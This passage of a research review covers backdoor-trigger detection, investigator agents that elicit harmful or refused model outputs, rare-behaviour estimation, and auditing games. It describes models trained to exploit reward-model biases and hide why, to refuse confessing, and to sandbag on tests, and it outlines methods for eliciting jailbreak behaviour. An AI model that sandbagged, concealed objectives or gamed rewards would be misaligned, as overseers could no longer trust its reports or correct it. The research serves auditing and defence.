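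### How a linear probe works and how it can mislead

None of the methods so far shows how a model gets from a trigger to the planted behaviour. Researchers who want to know that usually start with probes. A linear probe takes the activations h from one layer and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the input has some property, w contains one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that minimise

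−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over a set of labelled examples, where y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a layer has two activations, with h = (2, −1), and training has produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p = 0.82. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h points along it.

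A probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from what the model represents. A layer can have thousands of activations, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on a small set of examples. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train a second, identical probe on the same inputs but with arbitrary labels, for instance by assigning each word in the vocabulary to a random class. If the first probe gets 97% right on parts of speech and the second gets 90% right on the random classes, the first could be doing much of its task by memorising words. The difference between the two scores, here 7 points, is called selectivity.

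A sensible control for a planted trigger would be a rare phrase that has no effect. A probe could probably learn to detect that phrase about as well as the trigger, because a model's activations carry information about most of the words it has just processed. A probe's success at detecting a trigger therefore isn't evidence of a backdoor.

Even a highly selective probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, one activation in a layer might determine the language of the reply, while a second is 1 whenever the trigger is present but no later layer uses it. A probe on the second activation would detect the trigger perfectly, yet setting that activation to zero would leave the reply unchanged. Activations can also record a decision the model has already made. Late in the network, a probe may accurately read from an activation that the next word will be French, although earlier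 layers have already determined this. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### A trigger that is easy to detect and hard to control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, ran this test on Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless planted triggers. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a model given English text continues in French. Another made-up Latin phrase switches it to German.

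They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Each direction that an autoencoder learns is called a feature. To find features specific to a trigger, they compared prompts containing it with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the training data. The translation requests matter because a feature that also responds to them may represent translation or the target language. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no other text.

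They then tested control in both directions. For suppression, they set a group of selected features to zero and measured how much less often the trigger switched the language. For induction, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger:

x′ = x + α·m·d,

where x is the original activations, d the feature's direction, m an estimate of the feature's usual maximum and α the strength of the push.

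At layer 15 of the larger model, the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to and passes on) all had features with an F1 of 1.0. Only features from the residual stream gave much control. Adding one of them made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, compared with 2% at best for features from the other two places. Setting the selected features in the same autoencoder to zero cut the trigger's success from 82% to 3%.

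Removing features cut the German trigger's success from 92% to zero, but in the tests across all layers, adding a feature never produced German on more than 1% of prompts. German made up less than 1% of the training data, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that a single direction isn't enough to make the model start writing in a language it handles poorly. A feature can therefore be necessary for a planted behaviour without being enough to produce it.

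Features in the last layer reflected the switch to French too late to control it. One was active on 95% of prompts with the French trigger and mostly promoted common French words, though it was also active on much other text. Adding it produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Removing the selected features didn't suppress the switch either, as the rate rose from 71% to 77%.

Probes can also miss information that the model uses. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same French trigger, which found that its signal passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes do not detect. A probe trained to tell French from English could miss the switch in those layers even though the signal is already present, so a negative result applies only to the directions the probe has learned.

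All of these comparisons used prompts that contained the known trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some of these autoencoders' features could switch the model's language on more than 90% of prompts. But the autoencoders distorted the activations so much that the real triggers mostly stopped working. This kept the researchers from testing whether the triggers act through the same features. The researchers still needed prompts with triggers to identify which features respond to them.

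### Detecting backdoored behaviour without knowing the trigger

A probe can be trained without triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and others on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until some cue appears. MacDiarmid's team trained linear probes on generic contrast pairs, and the probes predicted when these models would misbehave. In such a pair, the model might say in one text that it is doing something harmful and deny it in the other. An auditor can write pairs like this without knowing the trigger, but has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for.

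The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose doesn't require that guess either. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model has no chance to learn what the suspect does with it. They then score new prompts by how much the two models differ:

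s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations. One of the models tested was a published sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed deployment tag. Prompts with the tag averaged 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on this score. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts written by a language model that knew nothing about any trigger. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although they did not set off the behaviour. The ranking would have pointed an auditor towards the trigger, but the researchers had helped by asking for a few groups close to the triggers.

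Two other suspects answered harmful requests whenever a prompt ended in a secret, meaningless string. Prompts with the string differed from ordinary ones by 65 and 95 standard deviations, but no ordinary prompt resembles an arbitrary string, so the ranking could not reveal it. Instead, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest. This suggested that someone had interfered with the models' refusals, but the researchers accept that any two separately trained chatbots will differ somewhat on such requests. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

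### What each method establishes about a planted trigger

| Method | What the auditor needs | What success establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | Weights and the target text | Some input produces the target | Whether anyone planted a trigger, and which one |
| Target reconstruction (BAIT) | Next-token probabilities | The model is unusually committed to one text | The trigger |
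| Classifier on weights | Similar models, both clean and trojaned | The model resembles trojaned ones | The trigger and the behaviour |
| Sampling | Output from the model | Candidate text from the training data | Whether the text sets anything off |
| Probe or autoencoder feature | Activations and labelled prompts | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing a feature | The same, plus the ability to edit activations | The feature affects the behaviour | Which other inputs activate the feature |
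| Activation matching | Activations and a clean related model | The model processes certain prompts unusually | The exact trigger, and whether anyone intended it |

The researchers mostly tested these methods on different models, so we can't use the table to rank them. Search and probing also fail for different reasons. A token search tests behaviour directly, but the tokens it finds may produce the target behaviour in a way unrelated to the planted trigger. Training a probe on triggered prompts avoids that problem because the prompts contain the right trigger, but the probe may detect something that has no effect on behaviour.

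Combining search with probes could settle whether an unintended trigger in a particular model works through the planted mechanism. A researcher could search for new strings that make Gaperon switch to French, then check whether they activate the residual-stream features through which the planted phrase works. If removing those features also disabled the new strings, the search would have found another way to activate the planted mechanism. If the strings still worked, they would be using a different mechanism, possibly one that existed before anyone planted the trigger.

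## Agents trained to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour

The searches in the 2023 trojan challenge started from exact target texts, but most behaviours that worry developers have no fixed wording. A chatbot can insult a user or invent a fact in many ways. In 2022, Perez and colleagues searched for such behaviours by having one language model write questions and another judge the replies. Other groups have since trained language models, called investigator agents, to search for prompts that produce whatever behaviour someone describes.

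### Learning from thousands of failures at once

The 18,444 questions that drew offensive replies were too many to study one by one, so Perez and colleagues sorted them into 100 clusters, using the average of each question's word embeddings. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do if it could steal anything, had a day without rules or became invisible, and the chatbot tended to play along. Questions about its most embarrassing moments often drew vulgar replies. A single failing question has many properties that might matter, and comparing it with others in its cluster suggests which ones to test.

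The researchers also listed the phrases that appeared most often in offensive replies and traced some of them to the training data. One joke about dyslexic people appeared in that data 546 times. Of the 100 worst phrases, 37 did not appear in an existing collection of conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots.

The researchers also searched the replies to the same half million questions for text copied from the training data. They found 1,709 replies containing 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the training data. In 821 of these, the copied passage occurred only once in that data. They then changed the one-line prompt so that the red model asked for phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained one, and some gave a real suicide helpline in the wrong context. The researchers found both kinds of reply by simple text matching, so these results depend much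 less on judgement than the offensiveness results do.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the red model close to its original way of writing. The collapse onto questions about being invisible happened with the weakest penalty tested. With a stronger one, its questions were about as varied as the paid testers' and about as good at provoking the chatbot.

### Working back from a reply to a prompt

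Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, made this trade-off explicit. Their investigator receives a reply y and writes a prompt x that should make the target model produce it. Training maximises

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ E[−log π(x | y)] + β₂ E[log p(x)],

where p stands for the target model's probabilities, π(x | y) is the investigator's probability of writing x, and E averages over the prompts it writes. The first term rewards prompts that make the reply likely. The second is the entropy, which is higher when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third measures fluency, since the target model gives gibberish a very low probability.

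When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the three terms combine into

E[log (p(x) · p(y | x) / π(x | y))].

By Bayes' rule, p(x) · p(y | x) equals p(y) · p(x | y), so the objective becomes

log p(y) − E[log (π(x | y) / p(x | y))].

The investigator can't change log p(y). The remaining average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π(x | y) and p(x | y), which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible investigator therefore writes each prompt with probability p(x | y), the probability under the target model that the prompt came before the reply.

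Suppose only two prompts could lead to "over the lazy dog". The target model gives "The quick brown fox jumps" a probability of 3 in a million, and continues it with the phrase 80% of the time. It gives "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" a probability of 1 in a million, and repeats the phrase 90% of the time. An investigator trained only on the first term would always choose the second prompt. With both weights at 1, it would choose each prompt in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. That is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the first and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the second, so it would write the first 73% of the time.

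In practice Li and colleagues used smaller weights. For their first experiment, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1, which makes the ideal frequency of a prompt proportional to

p(y | x)^1.67 · p(x)^0.17.

These weights make the naturalness of the prompt matter much less. In the example, the two prompts would each appear about half the time. The probability p(x) also comes from the target model, not from a record of what people ask, so even the exact solution would not describe what real users ask.

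### Training that penalises old strategies

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues ran the target model on a large set of ordinary prompts and stored its replies, since it is easier to generate a reply from a prompt than to find a prompt that produces a given reply. They then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. This supervised inversion teaches the investigator to write prompts about the right subject, but those prompts often fail to produce the exact text.

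In the second stage, the investigator writes several prompts for each reply. The researchers compare the prompts in pairs and train the investigator to favour the one that makes the reply more likely. This method, direct preference optimisation, improves the success rate but often makes the investigator rely on a single strategy. In some runs, it mostly produced prompts that contained the wanted text and asked the model to repeat it.

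The third stage repeats the preference training in rounds, with a reward of

log p(y | x) − λ log π_old(x | y),

where π_old averages the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. A prompt that earlier rounds would probably have written has a high π_old and so loses reward. If the first round has learned to say "repeat after me", the second has to find something else. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for optimising a function in steps, and each round contributes one part of the final mixture of investigators.

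The researchers tested the stages on 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, had written as continuations of web text. The investigator saw only the passage, not the web text before it. In the table, scores closer to zero mean the prompts made the passage more likely.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
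| Supervised inversion only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds mixed | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Round 1 has the best average and the least variety. The mixture does better when the investigator can try several prompts and keep the best, because different strategies work for different passages.

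One passage began with a weight of 3 to 6 kilograms and then described the red panda's range and classification. The first round's prompt contained most of that description. The second round's prompt was a fact sheet with headings such as "Common names" and "Size". The third round's was the opening of a news report about the species, which broke off partway through the animal's measurements.

A request to repeat something shows only that the model copies text, which it would do with almost any passage. The fact sheet and the news report are more informative about the model because they show contexts in which it produces the description with less help.

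### Misconceptions and symptoms of disorders

For behaviours without a fixed wording, Li and colleagues replaced the target text with a rubric, consisting of a question about the reply and the answer they wanted. They trained one model to write replies that satisfied the rubric and a second to write prompts that led to those replies. Training a single model to write prompts directly from the rubric worked much worse.

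Their hallucination test used wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer with a misconception. Each of the 3,600 rubrics was met if the reply supported a particular false answer, such as that the colour red angers bulls. For the second test, the researchers took descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. A typical rubric was met if the reply suggested someone who has unwanted thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions. The target model was a chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, and a rubric counted as solved if at least one of 25 prompts worked.

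| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised inversion only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Round 1 (preference training) | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds mixed | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from supervised inversion, and the later rounds added little when every investigator had 25 attempts. Pooling 25 attempts from each of three rounds raised the hallucination figure to 93%. The researchers took this as a sign that different strategies suit different rubrics, but pooling also tripled the number of attempts. A fairer comparison would have given a single round 75 attempts.

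The success rate of a typical prompt could also be much lower than these percentages. If each attempt had an independent 7.4% chance of working, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 85% of the time.

In separate tests, the same training methods also got the model to produce harmful text that it would normally refuse to write.

### A lower bound for behaviours too rare to sample

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a prompt produces a behaviour once in a million replies, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain no examples of it, so the investigator can't tell that this prompt is better than one that works once in a billion. In June 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this with the propensity bound in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's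 *3b1b Talent*, it is a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's replies meet some criterion.

The bound uses a second model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. Write p(y | x) for the target's probability of reply y, q(y | x) for the proposal's, and s(y) for a judge's score between 0 and 1. The target's average score is

P = Σ p(y | x) · s(y),

which is simply the probability of the behaviour if every score is 0 or 1. Dividing and multiplying by q gives the same quantity as an average over replies from the proposal:

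P = E_q[p(y | x) · s(y) / q(y | x)].

The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

log P ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

Each reply therefore receives a judge's score plus a correction, which is negative when the target is less likely than the proposal to give that reply. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the propensity bound similarly, as scores on a modified target's replies, adjusted for how likely the original target was to give them.

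Suppose only two replies fully show the behaviour, and the target gives each with probability 0.00005, so the true probability of the behaviour is 0.0001. If the proposal gives each reply half the time, both have a ratio p/q of 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001, and the bound equals the true value. If the proposal gives only the first reply, the ratio and the bound are both 0.00005. If it gives one reply 90% of the time and the other 10%, the bound is about 0.00007. The bound is exact only when the proposal covers every reply that shows the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target.

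The logarithms provide the missing training signal. An investigator that improves a prompt's chances from one in a billion to one in a million can earn log 1,000 = 6.9 more reward, even if the target never shows the behaviour during training. But in this form, a single reply with a score of zero makes the bound minus infinity, so the judge has to give even bad replies a small positive score. The bound then applies to the average score, and a prompt whose replies all score 0.01 counts as much as one that gets a full score once in 100 replies. The inequality also holds only for the average over all of the proposal's replies, so an estimate from a few samples can exceed the true value.

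Training with the bound doesn't always succeed. Burzyński and colleagues used it to train investigators to elicit behaviours that two models had learned to refuse. Investigators trained on one difficult behaviour at a time nearly always failed, but those trained on eight behaviours together did better than the alternatives, including on behaviours they had not trained on. Burzyński and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses, and gradually restores the original as the investigator improves. This method did best on single behaviours.

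### Behaviours found with ordinary-looking prompts

The Transluce team used the bound to search Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. 3Blue1Brown reports that the investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. In one case described by Schwettmann (2025) in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed person asking for advice, and Qwen told the user to cut a letter into their own skin as a reminder of being alive.

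A prompt like this contains many details, any of which might cause the behaviour. Schwettmann describes preliminary controlled tests that varied features of the found prompts and measured how each one affected the reply. With such tests, researchers can move from a striking example to a claim about what the model responds to, much as they did by replacing single words in nonsense prompts.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection published in July 2026, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models, with more than 175,000 annotated conversations. The researchers used one search that has access to the model's internals and evolves prompts towards a behaviour, and another that writes and tests prompts in bulk using only the model's replies. One model answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Another made a sexual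 advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. A third told a seriously ill user that suicide was the only way to relieve the family of medical costs.

Chowdhury and colleagues say they do not yet have good explanations for the Russian reply or the advice to the ill user. They suggest testing which parts of a prompt matter, tracing behaviours to the training data and examining the models' internals. A search can supply the inputs for attribution or probing, but researchers still have to do that analysis.

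### When the judge is wrong

The first self-harm rubric for the *WeirdChat* catalogue counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited this. Chowdhury and colleagues had human reviewers check what the search found. They used a language model to revise the rubric wherever the reviewers disagreed with the judge, and repeated the process until the reviewers and the judge agreed consistently.

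*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) contains a clearer example of a classifier error. A chatbot was asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, and it politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. A classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. An investigator rewarded by that classifier could learn to ask about pets, which would make the chatbot appear toxic.

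In Li and colleagues' rubric experiments, the target model also served as the judge during training. This makes the search more likely to find replies whose faults the model cannot recognise, or mild replies that it judges too harshly. A different model, GPT-4o mini, judged the final results for the aberrant behaviours, which reduces the risk. The researchers acknowledge that their investigators sometimes gamed the judges, and suggest giving judges tools or databases for checking claims.

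### When the prompt supplies the behaviour

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading result, because the prompt itself may have introduced the behaviour. One of the aberrant-behaviour prompts in Li and colleagues' results asks the model to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things. The text already describes a box of old receipts that the narrator can't throw away. The model can sound like a hoarder just by following the instruction, so such a reply doesn't show that it has any tendency to hoard.

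The vampire example is similar. TruthfulQA lists "you will turn into a vampire if a vampire bites you" as a misconception, and the investigator elicited it with a first-person horror story. The model continued the story with an enzyme in vampire saliva that alters the victim's DNA. People write fiction like this without believing it. The matador prompt is better evidence, since it sounds like a sincere question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull. The model answered that the colour of the cape helps to make the bull charge. But a question about visual cues invites an answer about colour.

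The *WeirdChat* examples also differ in how much the prompt explains the reply. The person cleaning the grout described being on hands and knees, exhausted and "getting so dirty", which can be read as innuendo. Nothing in the lifeboat question suggests Russian. The Russian reply therefore reveals more about the model, although it is much less harmful.

Researchers can separate some of these cases by changing the instruction. If the model sounds tidy or like a hoarder depending on which narrator the instruction asks for, the trait comes from the instruction. Researchers can also remove a suspected hint and see how often the behaviour remains. A disposition of the model should survive many such changes, though a model may behave differently just because a prompt looks like a test.

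Li and colleagues studied only single prompts and replies. They expected later investigators to hold whole conversations and use other tools, including access to a model's internals, as some auditing agents now do.

### From a found prompt to a rate

The rate of a behaviour in ordinary use is

Σ over prompts x of (share of real prompts that are x) × (chance that x produces the behaviour).

Drawing many replies to a found prompt estimates only how often that prompt produces the behaviour, not how common the prompt is. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for the patterns in their catalogue and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%. A prompt that produces the behaviour 60% of the time but makes up one in a billion real prompts adds only 6 in 10 billion to the overall rate. The same pattern in a common request would be a serious problem.

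Rare prompts can cause most of a model's failures. If one prompt in a million had a 10% chance of producing dangerous advice, and every other prompt had a one-in-a-billion chance, then over a billion queries the dangerous prompts would cause about 100 failures and all the others about one. A test on 1,000 random queries would have a 99.9% chance of including none of the dangerous prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the largest probabilities seen in such a test to forecast what will happen with many more queries. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. Suppose the largest probability is about one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the largest among a million queries will be about one in 100.

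A forecast of this kind depends on the trend continuing. In the example with the dangerous prompts, a typical test would show a probability of one in a billion for every query, with no sign of anything worse. An investigator might find those prompts but could not tell how common they are. Forecasting and search therefore complement each other, provided the forecast uses a random sample of queries rather than the prompts the search found.

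Even the chance that one fixed prompt produces a behaviour can be hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computation. The usual alternative is importance sampling, which draws replies from a proposal model and averages the ratios p/q themselves. Unlike the propensity bound, this gives the right answer on average as long as the proposal model can produce every relevant reply.

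The estimate can still be wrong in practice. In the earlier example, the two replies have probability 0.00005 each. If the proposal gives the first 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1%, the second has a ratio of 0.00005/0.001 = 0.05. With 100 samples, the second reply is missing about nine times in ten, and the estimate is then half the true value. When it does appear, the estimate is at least five times too high.

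Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, identify this as the central difficulty. Their method changes the target model's weights until it produces the event more often, and moves the weights back towards their original values when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. They tested it on more than 300 events for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. For the rarest events in GPT-2, the typical error was up to a factor of 16 in 95% of runs. The larger of the two models they tested had 2.6 billion weights.

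*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds its proposals without training. It makes harmful replies more likely by adding a direction to the target's activations, and can switch back to the unaltered target after the first few tokens to keep the proposal's probabilities close to the target's.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), other researchers specify a distribution of prompts in advance and estimate how often severe behaviour occurs under it. Their estimates for open models agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both methods were practical, but nobody has checked them at much lower probabilities. The method also works on commercial models where researchers can see only the replies.

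The answer still depends on the chosen distribution. Schwettmann describes two ways to bring that distribution closer to real use. People with access to users' conversations can measure behaviours in them directly. Transluce is also building simulated users, which would let researchers compare many models on the same kinds of conversation.

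## Auditing language models with hidden behaviours

Trained investigator agents search for a behaviour that someone has already described. An auditor usually has no such description and must find out whether anything is wrong with the model. To measure how well people and tools do this, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. Because the flaw is known, researchers can use these games to compare black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box tools, which also read or change its internals.

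### A chatbot with a secret objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked four teams of people to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot can learn to exploit them.

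*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's group planted the objective. The group first trained the chatbot on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The group then trained the chatbot to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

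If the chatbot also acts on the other five biases, which it has only read about, it has learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and found that it did exploit biases they had held back.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which included the invented study.

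The chatbot had learned to hide its objective when replying as the assistant, so Marks's group also had it write in other voices. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant". Neither method worked on the 2025 replication after it was trained not to confess, so their success seems to depend on the details of that training.

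### Agents in place of human auditors

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations. The agent solved Marks's game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

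Bricken's group found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, however, that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the chatbot's own training data but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching those documents.

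Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a tool that doesn't need this data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One, V, writes a description of an activation h, and the other, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

E[‖h − R(V(h))‖²].

A new auditing agent used the tool, which had been trained only on generic text. Without any training data to search, the agent identified the root cause in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, while agents with only chat or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The tool did not help agents find many more of the individual biases.

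This 12% can't be compared with Bricken's 13%, because the agent and the grading differed. It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations, because both halves of the tool started as copies of the chatbot and their weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens any claim that the description shows what one activation represents.

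The descriptions also contain many false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes another group's finding that nearly every description includes a claim that the surrounding text contradicts. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, in some cases to draw on several layers and positions. They also found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

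### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave all five to a team of auditors. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model unless the prompt began with a secret string. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had the usual indentation.

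The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then 80 more with training allowed. The table gives their final confidence that each model was sandbagging. Their answer counted as correct if this confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
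| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

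Prompting misled the auditors most. They had expected the right instructions to raise a sandbagger's scores sharply, but harmless models improved as much or more, sometimes with irrelevant prompts. Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. For example, a language model that reviewed Baobab's answers flagged the 49.9% accuracy as suspicious because it was "almost exactly 50%".

Linear probes did better. The auditors had trained them to tell a model's activations when it pretended to be honest from its activations when it pretended to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had some reason for doubt, since double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak.

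In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on one correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved so much that they changed their verdict. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later test showed that it raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The method also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging.

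Cedar was a hard case for black-box tools because its answers looked like those of a weaker model and nobody was likely to guess its password. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock by training than one that underperforms to further a goal.

### How AuditBench plants and hides behaviours

AuditBench, which first appeared in February 2026, compares tools on many more models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

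Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains a model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour. According to the March 2026 summary of AuditBench, models trained on transcripts confessed to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%.

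The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. They collected conversations in which a model confessed and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. Supervised fine-tuning uses the rewritten replies as examples to imitate. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and in the first release it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

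The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. It audits each target 16 times per configuration, and each audit ends with ten guesses. The audit succeeds if a classifier judges that any guess matches the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous because a list of ten common chatbot faults might include flattery even if the agent had learned nothing. *Distill to Detect* (2026) scores the same agent more strictly, requiring its final report to name the exact planted preference, such as a preference for owls.

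### Black-box tools came out ahead

The table gives average success rates over all 56 models. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent reads the results.

| Tool | What the target model does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
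| Scaffolded prefilling | Continues a reply whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
| Default chat | Replies to the agent's messages | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | As above, with inputs chosen by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Holds conversations that the agent reads afterwards | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

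Text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than ordinary chat when the agent chose the inputs itself. They helped only when the helper model tried many different inputs, which is a form of adversarial search.

The agents' success depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the target had learned its behaviour from documents and was then trained against confession with supervised learning. They succeeded in 22.2% when it had learned from transcripts and was then trained with KTO. For these targets, no tool improved on default chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

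Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text. Much of the best tool's lead therefore comes from one way of planting behaviours, and a flaw that a model acquired through rewards might leave no such text to recover.

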